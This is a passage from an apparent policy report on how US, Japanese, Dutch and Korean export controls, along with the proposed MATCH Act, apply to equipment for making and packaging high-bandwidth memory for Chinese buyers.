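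The same paragraph also requires the bonder to be specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List* explains that double quotation marks indicate a term with a separate legal definition. In ordinary use, the term refers to a circuit that joins bare dies or other components in a single unit, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. A processor and its HBM fit that description fairly well, and a stack of DRAM dies may fit too. But a seller could argue that its machine was designed for general flip-chip work and not specially for such circuits.

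The second paragraph covers computer-controlled equipment "for producing multiple bonds in a single operation". A thermocompression bonder does this whenever it presses down a die with thousands of solder bumps, so it probably belongs in 3B991 whatever the first paragraph means. It is less clear whether the second paragraph covers the equipment for SK hynix's method, in which a machine places the dies and an oven later melts all the joints. The placement machine may not make any finished bonds. The oven makes thousands at once, so the paragraph might cover it if read literally, although the listed examples are all bonders.

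Neither paragraph mentions die thickness. A thickness limit would affect makers of unrestricted products as well as HBM makers. Canon, for example, advertises die bonders that can pick up chips just over 20 microns thick, about as thin as the core dies in an HBM4 stack, but it describes these machines as gluing chips to lead frames, the metal supports in many ordinary packages.

Hybrid bonders are the hardest to classify. The oxide surfaces stick when they touch, and the copper pads usually join later, when heated in a furnace. The bonder's work could be described as making a single oxide bond or as starting thousands of copper bonds. The surfaces also need cleaning first, and 3B993 covers equipment designed for "dry surface decontamination". A separate cleaning module could therefore be subject to stricter rules than the bonder, though BIS gave no sign that it was considering hybrid bonding.

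Companies that sell these tools often serve several parts of the packaging industry. A directory in Chip Scale Review (2023) lists the Dutch company BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi) as a supplier of die bonders, high-accuracy flip-chip bonders and package saws, and Japan's Ayumi Industry as a supplier of wafer bonders. A control by company name would therefore cover many machines that have little to do with HBM.

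### Lithography for interposers

The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the wiring on an advanced chip, so a packaging site does not need the most advanced lithography machines. Many use light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres. With the US formula for the smallest feature, a machine at that wavelength and an aperture of 0.6 gives:

0.25 × 365 ÷ 0.6 = 152 nanometres

This is more than three times the limit of 45 nanometres in 3B001 and 3B993. Reaching 45 nanometres at this wavelength would require a numerical aperture of about 2, twice the maximum for a lens in air.

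These machines instead fall under 3B991, which covers wafer lithography equipment that uses a wavelength below 400 nanometres or can print patterns smaller than 2.5 microns. The entry excludes contact and proximity aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer or just above it and can pattern coarse features such as solder bumps. Another criterion, an overlay "no better than" 0.3 microns, appears to be reversed, because it covers the less accurate machines. This matters little in practice, because most modern machines meet one of the other criteria.

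### Moulding, inspection and testing

3B991 has no paragraph for moulding presses, which surround the finished stack or package with resin. Its closest paragraph covers machines that heat-seal caps onto certain ceramic packages.

Inspection tools have their own entry in the anti-terrorism tier, 3B992, which includes optical systems that compare patterns to find defects of 0.6 microns or less on processed wafers. The stricter entry 3B993 covers inspection equipment for 300-millimetre wafers that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less, but checking solder bumps does not usually require such fine resolution. An X-ray machine that looks for gaps inside solder joints is probably outside these paragraphs, because they describe optical or electron-beam inspection.

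Electrical testing requires a prober to make contact with the wafer and a tester to send and read the signals. ECCN 3B992 covers probers that can test devices with more than 68 terminals, a threshold well below HBM's minimum of 1,024 data connections. It also covers fast testers for integrated circuits, but a note excludes those specially designed for memory, so the testers used for HBM stacks may be unlisted.

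### The line tool by tool

The table gives the usual status of each tool when a seller ships it to an ordinary Chinese customer. The countries are where leading suppliers are headquartered, though many build their machines elsewhere. "Footnote 5 tier" means 3B993 or 3B994, and "unlisted" means the tool does not appear to fit any of the entries discussed here. Where the text is ambiguous, the table gives the likely answer, and an exporter would need to ask BIS for a formal one. Other governments may impose their own licence requirements.

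| Tool | Main supplier countries | US status for China |
|---|---|---|
| Via etcher | United States, Japan, United Kingdom | Country-wide licence if it meets 3B001.c.4; otherwise often Footnote 5 or anti-terrorism tier |
| Reveal etcher | United States, United Kingdom | Country-wide licence if it meets 3B001.c.3; otherwise usually anti-terrorism tier |
| Multi-chip design software | United States | Country-wide licence |
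| Via liner and barrier deposition | United States, Japan | Mostly anti-terrorism tier |
| Copper plating | United States, Japan | Unlisted |
| Temporary bonder | Austria, Germany, Japan | Probably unlisted |
| Debonder | Austria, Germany, Japan | Unclear: anti-terrorism tier or unlisted |
| Grinder for HBM wafers | Japan | Probably anti-terrorism tier |
| Polisher | United States, Japan | Mostly unlisted |
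| Dicing saw | Japan | Unclear: anti-terrorism tier or unlisted |
| Thermocompression bonder | South Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, Japan | Probably anti-terrorism tier |
| Hybrid bonder | Netherlands, Austria, Japan | Unclear: anti-terrorism tier or unlisted |
| Interposer lithography | Japan, United States, Netherlands | Mostly anti-terrorism tier |
| Moulding press | Japan, Netherlands, Singapore | Unlisted |
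| Optical inspection | United States, Israel | Anti-terrorism tier for defects of 0.6 microns or less |
| Wafer prober | Japan | Anti-terrorism tier |
| HBM tester | Japan, United States | Probably unlisted |

The country-wide licences mostly cover etching and design, where American suppliers are strong. The machines that limit how many dies a plant can thin and stack come mostly from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Europe. Where suppliers are based may help explain what the licences cover, since American tools are the easiest for Washington to restrict on its own, but BIS did not give this as a reason.

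Under the anti-terrorism tier, a seller has to work out whether a machine fits the description, but can then sell it to most customers without permission. A treaty might borrow this feature, which is closer to declaring machines than to denying them to buyers. Inspectors could not use 3B991 as written, however, because they would have to decide whether "hybrid integrated circuits" and "multiple bonds" covered the machines they wanted to count.

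### Changes in 2025 and 2026

BIS does not appear to have added any packaging tools to these entries since December 2024. *Classification Details*, an unofficial online copy of the control list, still showed 3B991 in late October 2026 with its December 2024 heading and only anti-terrorism controls. The most recent amendments it listed were the rules of December 2024 and January 2025. Another page of *Classification Details* shows that the heading of 3B994 has expanded slightly since December 2024 and now also covers "specially designed" components and accessories.

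The main rules of early 2026 concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that eased reviews for some finished processors, did not amend the control list. The April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) covered the approval of chip designers. As of early December 2026, a supplier of an ordinary thermocompression bonder therefore still seems to need no US licence for most Chinese customers, unless an end-use or end-user rule applies.

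## End-use, end-user and foreign-product rules as a substitute for listing

A thermocompression bonder that most Chinese companies could buy without a US licence may still require one because of who the buyer is, what the buyer makes, or what BIS has told the seller. These rules cover some of the sales that a country-wide control on bonders would cover. But they apply only to machines under US jurisdiction, and a Korean bonder with little American content usually falls under that jurisdiction only through a foreign direct product rule.

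### Advanced chip plants and Chinese toolmakers

Section 744.23 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, contains the main end-use controls. One of them covers supplies to Chinese plants that make advanced-node chips, even when the items are on no control list. An American company therefore needs a licence to supply an unlisted copper plating tool if it knows the tool will fill vias in a Chinese plant that makes advanced DRAM.

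The rule is narrower when the seller knows that a plant makes chips but not whether they are advanced. It then requires a licence only for equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list, including items under the weak 3B991 entry. A seller that couldn't find out whether the chips were advanced would need a licence for a 3B991 sputtering tool for lining vias, but not for the unlisted plating tool.

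The control on supplies to Chinese toolmakers, also in section 744.23, has covered makers of 3B991 bonders since BIS removed the front-end qualifier. An American supplier could therefore need a licence to send a listed laser to a Chinese bonder maker. If the toolmaker wanted a complete bonder to copy its design, the sale would probably count as helping to develop equipment.

The toolmaker control also covers indirect supplies. An American company needs a licence to send a listed component to Malaysia if it knows that another company there will build the component into a motor controller for a Chinese bonder. This applies even if the finished bonder is not under US jurisdiction.

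BIS generally applies a presumption of denial to licence applications under section 744.23 when the end user is headquartered in China, and a presumption of approval when the end user is American or from a country in group A:5 or A:6. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside the section's licence requirements performs the same function. Case-by-case review could help an American bonder maker, because Chinese buyers can buy from Korean, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

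### A packaging plant across the road

The controls on chip plants depend on what happens in a "facility", and BIS considers each building a separate facility. If a Chinese memory maker produces DRAM wafers in one building and stacks the dies in another, a company supplying a bonder for the stacking building can argue that the building does not produce advanced-node chips. The supplier can also rely on the exclusion for back-end work.

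BIS added Red Flag 27 for connected buildings in December 2024. If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins the destination to a building that produces advanced-node chips, the exporter must assume that the destination produces them too. BIS treats the two buildings as one facility until the red flag is resolved, which requires an advisory opinion from BIS confirming that the destination's own technology is not advanced.

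This rule is useful for front-end tools. Without it, a chipmaker could put its etchers in one building and its plating tools next door, pass wafers between them on an overhead track, and describe the second building as an ordinary factory. The rule is less useful for bonders, because a company can truck finished wafers to the stacking plant in sealed carriers instead of connecting the buildings with a bridge. The argument that stacking is back-end work would also still apply if the buildings were connected, or even if the bonder were in the DRAM plant itself.

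The strength of that argument depends on whether stacking changes the chip's technology level. It probably does if it turns ordinary dies into a device that counts as advanced-node under the density test, and the stacking plant would then itself be an advanced facility, wherever it was located. But HBM dies may already count as advanced because of their vias, so a seller could reply that stacking does not change their level. The text of section 744.23 does not settle the question.

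A site that only mounts finished HBM stacks beside finished processors has a stronger case for falling outside the control, because its work changes neither the size of the transistors nor the density of the memory. Section 744.23 probably does not cover an American flip-chip bonder sold to a stand-alone Chinese packaging site, even if the exporter knows that the site assembles AI accelerators. The sale may need no licence unless the site or another party to the sale is on the Entity List, or BIS has sent the exporter a letter about it.

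### US persons, private letters and named buyers

US persons, including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, need a licence for certain kinds of support even when the item involved is outside US jurisdiction. In December 2024, BIS aligned part of this rule with its country-wide equipment controls. The rule now covers foreign-made via etchers and reveal etchers that meet the descriptions in 3B001, as well as multi-chip design software, regardless of who in China receives them.

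That part of the rule does not cover bonders and grinders, and the older restriction on supporting advanced chip plants excludes back-end work. An American engineer could therefore probably install a Korean bonder at a stand-alone packaging site in China without a licence, but would need one to install a foreign-made via etcher that met the 3B001 description.

Under section 744.23, BIS can also impose a licence requirement by informing a person or company that a specific export to a certain end user needs a licence. The reason must be an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in, or diverted to, one of the restricted end uses. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this specific notice. If the notice is oral, written notice must follow within two working days.

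Such a letter can cover any item under US jurisdiction, so BIS could use one to stop an American company from selling an unlisted moulding press to a suspect packaging site. It works quickly and needs no technical definition, but it applies only to the company that receives it. A competitor selling the same press would have no notice of the risk, although under the regulations it would still be subject to the ordinary end-use controls. BIS can also inform companies by amending the regulations, which makes the requirement public.

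The Entity List is easier to apply than end-use rules because the seller can look up the buyer's name. For most listed companies, the licence requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including tools that are not on a control list themselves. In December 2024 BIS gave some Chinese companies a Footnote 5 designation because of their potential to support advanced chip production. BIS said that industry had asked it to identify advanced plants publicly, since exporters had struggled to work out which ones the end-use rules covered.

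Several of the 2024 red flags concern listed companies that try to buy under another name. An exporter has to investigate if a new customer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or orders a machine that the exporter designed for a customer now on the list. Another red flag is an order from a distributor with no factory for a machine that the supplier would normally customise or install. These red flags suit bonders fairly well, because a supplier that has to set up a machine at the buyer's plant should eventually learn where the machine is going.

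### Foreign-made machines that contain a chip

According to BIS, Chinese companies of concern kept buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. In December 2024, BIS therefore created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.

The equipment rule covers foreign-made machines in the most restricted parts of the control list when the seller knows they are going to Macau or a D:5 country. Among packaging tools, it can cover the via etchers and reveal etchers in 3B001 but not bonders in 3B991. It exempts exports by companies located in any of the 33 countries that BIS lists in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the regulations, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. This exemption does not apply if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters elsewhere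 are also exempt if their government lists the same item and applies the same licence review policy.

Japanese and British makers of via-etching machines are therefore exempt from this US licence requirement when they ship the machines from their home countries. They could need a US licence if a subsidiary in Malaysia shipped the same machines, because the exemption depends on where the exporter is located.

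The Footnote 5 rule depends on the buyer and covers much more equipment, including most of 3B991. A foreign-made machine falls under it only if the seller knows that a Footnote 5 entity is a party to the transaction, such as the purchaser or end user, or that the machine will go into equipment such an entity has made or ordered. The machine must also meet a product test based on its connection to American technology.

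A bonder can meet the product test because of a single chip. Its motor controller, for example, might contain a chip from a Taiwanese plant that uses an American etcher. If that etcher is a major component of the plant, the chip counts as a product of American technology, and the bonder meets the test even if its maker has never bought anything from the United States.

Tracing every chip in this way would be very difficult, so BIS added Red Flag 26. If a machine fits one of the relevant equipment entries and contains at least one integrated circuit, the seller has to treat it as probably meeting the product test. BIS presumes that any given chip was made with an American tool. To rebut that presumption, a seller would have to show that none of the chips in the machine were. Any modern bonder contains chips, so in practice nearly all bonders that fit 3B991 meet the test.

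BIS also removed the usual 25 percent allowance for American content for some chipmaking machines going to Footnote 5 entities. The allowance does not apply if the machine is a listed type and contains a US-origin chip from the control list's electronics, computer or telecommunications categories.

Red Flag 26 does not apply to an unlisted tool such as a moulding press, no matter how many chips the tool contains. The foreign-product rule may or may not cover a foreign hybrid bonder, depending on how its maker interprets ECCN 3B991.

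### The same bonder from South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore

A machine that meets the product test falls under US jurisdiction, but that does not by itself create a licence requirement. The requirement also depends on where the machine is shipped from and where the seller's ultimate parent is headquartered.

Suppose companies in South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore each offer the same 3B991 bonder to a Footnote 5 entity in China. Each makes the machine in its own country, with American content well below 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts South Korea and the Netherlands in Country Group A:5 and Singapore in A:6. Of the three countries, only the Netherlands appears in supplement no. 4.

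| Maker's headquarters and place of shipment | In A:5 | In supplement no. 4 | US licence for a 3B991 bonder | US licence for a 3B993 tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the Singaporean sale of the bonder needs a US licence. The Korean sale does not need one because the requirement covers only the more sensitive tools in 3B993 for countries that are in A:5 but not in supplement no. 4. The Korean and Dutch governments can still impose their own requirements.

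The result changes if the companies move their production. A Korean company shipping the bonder from a factory in Singapore would need a licence, but a Dutch company shipping it from there would not. The Singaporean company could avoid the requirement by making the bonder in South Korea and shipping it from there, because the requirement for 3B991 exports does not apply to shipments from A:5 countries.

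Sales from stock already in China are treated differently. If the Korean company's Chinese subsidiary sold a bonder from its warehouse to a Footnote 5 entity, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need a licence, though the same sale by the Dutch company's subsidiary would not. But if the Footnote 5 entity was already the intended user when the Korean company's bonder left South Korea, moving it from the warehouse to the factory would not count as a transfer. The licence requirement could therefore depend on whether the customer ordered the machine before or after it was shipped.

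Section 744.23 does not close these gaps, because BIS exempted deliveries to Footnote 5 entities from the section's controls on chip plants. BIS said the Entity List rules already required a licence for the items concerned, but those rules do not require one for the Korean and Dutch bonders in this example.

Even the Singaporean company has some chance of approval. Unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a different review policy, BIS reviews an application case by case when a foreign-made item that needs no licence does the same job. The company could cite the Korean and Dutch bonders as such items.

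These rules appear unchanged since early 2025. Morrison Foerster lists four changes in the rule of 19 November 2026, and none concerns chipmaking equipment.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

The Entity List applies to the organisations it names, so it does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiary that is a separate legal entity. A Footnote 5 entity could put its packaging business in a new, unlisted subsidiary. A supplier would still have to investigate any red flags and consider whether the parent was a party to the sale.

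The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was meant to close this gap. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more of them. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a packaging site and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the site because their combined stake was 55 percent.

The rule remains suspended through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no policy reason for the latest extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the trade truce. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that this implemented the results of the latest trade talks. The matching periods suggest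 a reciprocal arrangement.

Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January. It could return in a different form, since BIS says it will consider public comments on it in future rulemaking. Until then, a majority-owned packaging subsidiary that is not itself listed can often buy tools that its parent cannot.

BIS still considers ownership when it regulates chips. Its November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check whether customers have direct or indirect owners in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS presented these checks as part of complying with the new control on remote computing, so they do not replace the Affiliates Rule for sellers of bonders.

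### What the government learns about installed tools

Rules based on what the seller knows and who the buyer is can block the shipment of a bonder to a company that makes AI chips while allowing an identical one to go to a maker of car sensors. A rule based only on the machine's technical description can't make that distinction. Rules based on knowledge and identity can also cover a new type of tool before anyone has written a control-list entry for it. They work best when the seller knows the customer well and has something to lose by breaking US law.

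End-use, end-user and foreign-product rules produce very little information about how many tools China has. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100 identical 3B991 bonders, 40 of them for Footnote 5 entities. If all 100 came directly from South Korea, the US licensing system would record none. If they came from Singapore, it would record up to 40. China's capacity to stack memory would be the same in both cases. Bonders made in China would not be recorded in either case. A licence application shows only that someone wanted to sell a machine, not that it was delivered or is still running.

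A seller that decides it needs no licence usually keeps the record of that judgement in its own files. Two honest suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same plant, and a supplier deceived by its customer would have nothing to report. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that controls on AI processors would work better with "verifiable technical metrics", such as the number of transistors. It has not made a comparable change for bonders.

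License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility, a small part of the December 2024 rule, creates a record of installed machines. It lets suppliers sell less sensitive equipment to certain Entity List plants that do not currently make advanced-node chips. Only one entity was eligible when the rule came out. The exception excludes tools in the stricter equipment entries, but a 3B991 bonder could qualify.

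The supplier has to notify BIS 45 days before shipment, giving the buyer's address, a description of the machine, its price and the expected shipping date. Within 30 days of installing chipmaking equipment, it has to report what it installed, where and when. It must then confirm every February that the equipment is not producing advanced-node chips, until at least five years after it last services the equipment. BIS expected 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year.

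An inspector could use records like these to build a register of machines, provided they also covered domestic suppliers, resales and scrapped equipment. Under the exception, the seller provides the information, whereas a treaty could require the plant to declare every bonder it has. This requirement would apply regardless of who owned the plant or whether it made advanced chips, so the inspector could count the machines without first settling either question.

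## Japanese, Dutch and Korean controls and the pressure to align them

A Korean or Dutch bonder that needs no US licence may still need a Korean or Dutch one, but it rarely does, because none of the control lists that Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea adopted up to 2025 appears to name bonders, grinders or dicing saws. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would press these governments to copy US equipment controls. The bill does not name bonders, but it could stop their delivery to CXMT and some other Chinese chipmakers.

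All three countries take much of their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds items by consensus. Russia is a member, so since 2022 US allies have put many new chipmaking tools on national lists instead.

### Japan

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 items of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, effective 23 July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for annealing and one for inspecting masks. METI required a licence for every destination and did not name China. Exporters can use simplified bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, but each sale to China needs an individual licence.

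The items describe front-end tools and overlap heavily with the list that BIS published three months later. None covers tools for bonding, thinning or dicing, so Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu, the Japanese companies that lead the market for grinders and dicing saws, normally need no licence under these items to supply a Chinese HBM plant. An etcher sold for making vias might meet one of the etching descriptions, but the plating item, like the American one, covers only cobalt.

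METI has since lengthened the list. In September 2024 it added scanning electron microscopes for examining chips, technology for gate-all-around transistors, chips that work at very low temperatures, and quantum computers. In May 2025 it added more items, including advanced chips, more lithography equipment and coolers for quantum computers. Neither group seems to include bonders, grinders or saws. It is less certain whether any of the 2025 items matches the US entries for via etchers.

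Japanese law also lets METI inform an exporter that a particular shipment of unlisted goods needs a licence, much as BIS does with its letters. But METI can do this only if there is a risk that the goods will contribute to weapons, whereas BIS can act because a tool may help make advanced chips. METI could require a licence for a grinder bound for a military supplier, but would have a harder case for one bound for a commercial memory plant unless it treated AI chips as a military input.

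### The Netherlands

The Dutch government can impose its own export controls because Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Dutch regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence for exports from the EU of certain immersion lithography machines, some deposition tools and the protective covers for extreme ultraviolet masks.

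The government extended the controls in September 2024 to two older immersion machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the 1970i and 1980i. In April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment. Neither the original regulation nor these additions appear to cover the hybrid bonders made by Besi, so a Besi bonder going to an ordinary Chinese packaging site normally needs no Dutch licence.

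In November 2025, the EU added several kinds of lithography, deposition and etching equipment to its common control list, which applies in every member state. EU-wide controls can cover leading makers of temporary bonders for packaging in Austria and Germany, where the Dutch regulation does not apply. But the update does not seem to have added bonders of any kind.

Article 4 of the EU regulation also allows ad hoc requirements. A government can inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be for use in a weapons programme or, in a country under an arms embargo, for a military end use. If the Dutch government wanted to control all hybrid bonders going to China, adding them to the national list under Article 9 would be the more natural route. This would still miss some machines, because Besi builds many of its products in Malaysia and a Dutch rule on goods leaving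 the EU does not ordinarily apply to a bonder that has never been in the EU.

### South Korea

South Korea has two relevant systems. The list of strategic items under the Foreign Trade Act covers goods and technology that could have a military use, and a separate system protects Korean companies' know-how. The list mostly follows Wassenaar and the other multilateral regimes, which have no entry for thermocompression bonders. Hanmi Semiconductor, the leading Korean supplier of these machines, therefore normally needs no Korean licence to export them to China.

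South Korea's government can also require a "situational licence" for goods outside the list. It usually does this only when it suspects the goods will be used for weapons, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, it gradually extended the requirement to more than a thousand types of industrial goods going to Russia and Belarus. It could probably do something similar for bonders going to China, although that would be much harder politically.

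The second system protects "national core technologies", including design and process technology for DRAM at 30 nanometres or below and the technology for stacking it in three dimensions. A company must notify the government before transferring such technology abroad, or get its approval if public money helped fund the research. SK hynix could not freely send a Chinese partner its process recipe for stacking HBM, but the system does not stop it from selling finished stacks or Hanmi from selling bonders. The US rules are therefore the main legal obstacle to exporting Korean HBM to China.

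A company can also stop selling without being legally required to. In May 2025 the trade publication EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping thermocompression bonders. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed the report as a rumour and put Hanmi's share of the market for bonders used on HBM3E at 90 percent. EE Times China expected a halt to sharply slow China's HBM expansion and raise wafer costs by nearly 30 percent. It described the only Chinese competitor, PrecisioNext, as unproven in mass production.

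The report deserves caution. It also said that China's leading DRAM maker had started mass production of HBM2 in late 2024, but Downing found in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. The report did not establish whether Washington had any part in Hanmi's supposed decision. If Hanmi did stop, it could resume at any time, because the halt would not have created a licence requirement. Hanmi also would not have had to tell any government how many bonders it had already delivered.

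### What allies gained by matching the US list

Washington has mostly offered allies the chance to issue the licences themselves. BIS set the pattern in October 2023, when it removed the usual allowance for American content from some immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese plants, unless the exporting country had put the same machine on its own control list. The Dutch government listed the 1970i and 1980i eleven months later, and ASML then applied for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

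The December 2024 rule extended this arrangement to many more tools through exemptions from its equipment controls. Japan and the Netherlands were exempted outright, while South Korea is exempted for an item only if it matches the US listing and review policy for that item.

This has some value for an ally because its own officials decide each case, its companies deal with one government, and it doesn't have to accept in principle that US law applies to a machine built on its territory. Washington gets a control that foreign companies are more likely to obey, with a local agency to enforce it.

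The bargain had very little effect on packaging tools, because BIS had no country-wide control on bonders or grinders for allies to match. Korean bonders already needed no US licence in most cases, so adding them to Seoul's control list would only have cost Hanmi sales.

The exemption was also loose for the countries that received it outright, because it applies whether or not they control the items themselves. BIS was relying on these governments to adopt similar controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a US habit of tightening its own controls first and giving the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. Many in Congress now think the two countries have had enough time.

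The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that Dutch and Japanese controls still fall short. It points to the hundreds of older deep ultraviolet lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers have imported and used, with repeated exposures, to make advanced logic chips. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, counters that European controls work and that there is no leakage. Both could be right, because a machine that the Netherlands never listed can legally reach a Chinese plant.

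### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April. The House bill sets out a sequence of steps that begins the day it becomes law.

US officials would start negotiating with allies immediately. Within 60 days they would send Congress a list of the equipment and Chinese facilities to be covered. By day 150 they would either certify that every "allied supplier country" (one that makes any of the covered equipment) had matching controls or name the countries that did not.

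For each country named, the United States would then have to claim jurisdiction over covered equipment exported from there and refuse licences to ship it to China. It would also have to prohibit deliveries of nearly any item to the covered facilities and refuse permission to service machines inside them. Servicing includes repairs, calibration, training and remote software updates, so the bill would also affect machines that China already has.

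The bill would claim US jurisdiction over any foreign machine that had controlled US content or contained a chip presumed to come from a plant using American tools. BIS already makes this presumption about chips in Red Flag 26, but there it matters only for certain machines and buyers, whereas under the bill it would apply to almost any modern tool. ChinaTalk notes that, in theory, a company that ignored the controls could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of American technology.

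If an ally later adopted matching controls, the US agencies could lift theirs, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. This reverses the December 2024 arrangement, which exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the start. Later House versions of the bill mention removing existing exemptions for allies as one way to extend US controls.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same deadline but emphasizes negotiation more. It calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable path. Before extending controls to a country, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security.

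### Which tools the bill names

Press coverage has focused on lithography and cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes in very cold wafers. Both original versions also named "through silicon via deposition and etch tools", so they included equipment for making HBM. They did not name bonders, grinders, dicing saws or debonders.

The House bill's wording on via tools was much broader than the US entry for via etchers because it covered tools regardless of performance, including slower etchers. The term "deposition" might also have covered copper plating tools, but the bill contained no test for whether a general-purpose plating tool was a via tool.

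The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), drafted for the Foreign Affairs Committee in April, dropped the named tools and gave allies more time. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an amendment had removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers. The reference to via tools also disappeared from the text. The committee passed the bill, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

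In June Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It kept the longer deadline and let officials send their certifications to Congress confidentially.

| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Equipment included from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Immersion lithography, via etching and deposition, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition; tools already needing a licence; 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials exclude an item |
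| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | The same named tools; tools already needing a licence; 3B993 unless officials exclude an item |
| House substitute, 20 April | 240 days | 60 days | 3B001, 3B002 and some lithography in 3B993; tools already facing a presumption of denial |
| House amendment, 16 June | 240 days | 60 days | 3B001, 3B002 and some lithography in 3B993 |

The later House versions still cover fast via etchers and reveal etchers, because both are listed in 3B001. But these versions also restore that entry's performance conditions and no longer cover most tools for lining and filling vias.

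One clause in the earlier versions could have had a much wider effect on packaging. It covered all equipment that needed a US licence for "any destination in a country of concern", a group that includes Iran and North Korea as well as China. Bonders and grinders in the anti-terrorism tier need licences for Iran and North Korea, so a literal reading would have put them under a country-wide control for China too. The clause was probably meant to cover only tools that already needed a licence for China, since the literal reading would make the list of named tools largely unnecessary. The April substitute limited the clause to tools facing a presumption of denial, which did not fully remove the ambiguity, and the June amendment omitted it.

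Officials could also add tools each year. The House bill's test is whether any country of concern makes the tool in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. If EE Times China was right about PrecisioNext, thermocompression bonders would have met this test in May 2025. The later House versions also require officials to identify equipment that warrants control on national security grounds, which leaves them some discretion.

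Under the Senate bill's more exact test, a type of tool meets the definition only if China and the other countries of concern cannot supply 75 percent of their own current demand with comparable tools. "Comparable" means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to choose the Chinese tool as the leading one. If chipmakers in the countries of concern wanted 200 bonders a year and toolmakers there could supply 150 comparable ones, bonders would fall outside the definition.

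The bill would drop a tool from the list once China could make enough of it, so officials would need estimates of Chinese production and demand. Treaty inspectors would want similar figures, but they would most need a count of Chinese-made machines after the tool came off the list.

### Bonders for CXMT

The bill's controls on facilities would affect packaging more than its list of equipment would. They would apply to any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, bound for a covered Chinese plant. Every version covers plants that make advanced-node chips and plants belonging to Chinese toolmakers. Each also refers to a 2022 law that names the logic chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory.

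If Hanmi wanted to sell CXMT a thermocompression bonder, CXMT would probably not get it, whether or not South Korea had matched the US controls. If South Korea had not matched them, the United States could claim jurisdiction because the bonder contains chips, and would have to prohibit the delivery because CXMT's plant is a covered facility. If South Korea had matched them, Korean officials would review the sale under a policy of denial in the original bills or a presumption of denial in the later House versions.

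The sale could escape the US extension if South Korea did not count as an allied supplier country, because the extension applies to exports from countries that officials have named. Bonders alone would not qualify South Korea unless officials added them to the equipment list. But Korean companies also make deposition and etching tools, and a single covered tool would be enough to qualify the country.

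A Chinese packaging site that mounts HBM beside processors does not clearly make advanced-node chips, so it could still buy bonders unless one of the named companies owned it. The original bills also covered companies that had joint ventures, research agreements or similar arrangements with Huawei, CXMT and others. A packaging contractor developing a new process with Huawei would therefore have lost access to foreign tools. The later House versions dropped the wording on such arrangements.

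All versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China. This bill would not stop SK hynix from equipping its DRAM plant in Wuxi, but a new plant would not qualify. The exemption removes one of the larger drawbacks of cooperation for Seoul, though Korean toolmakers would still lose Chinese customers.

### Opposition and the defence bill

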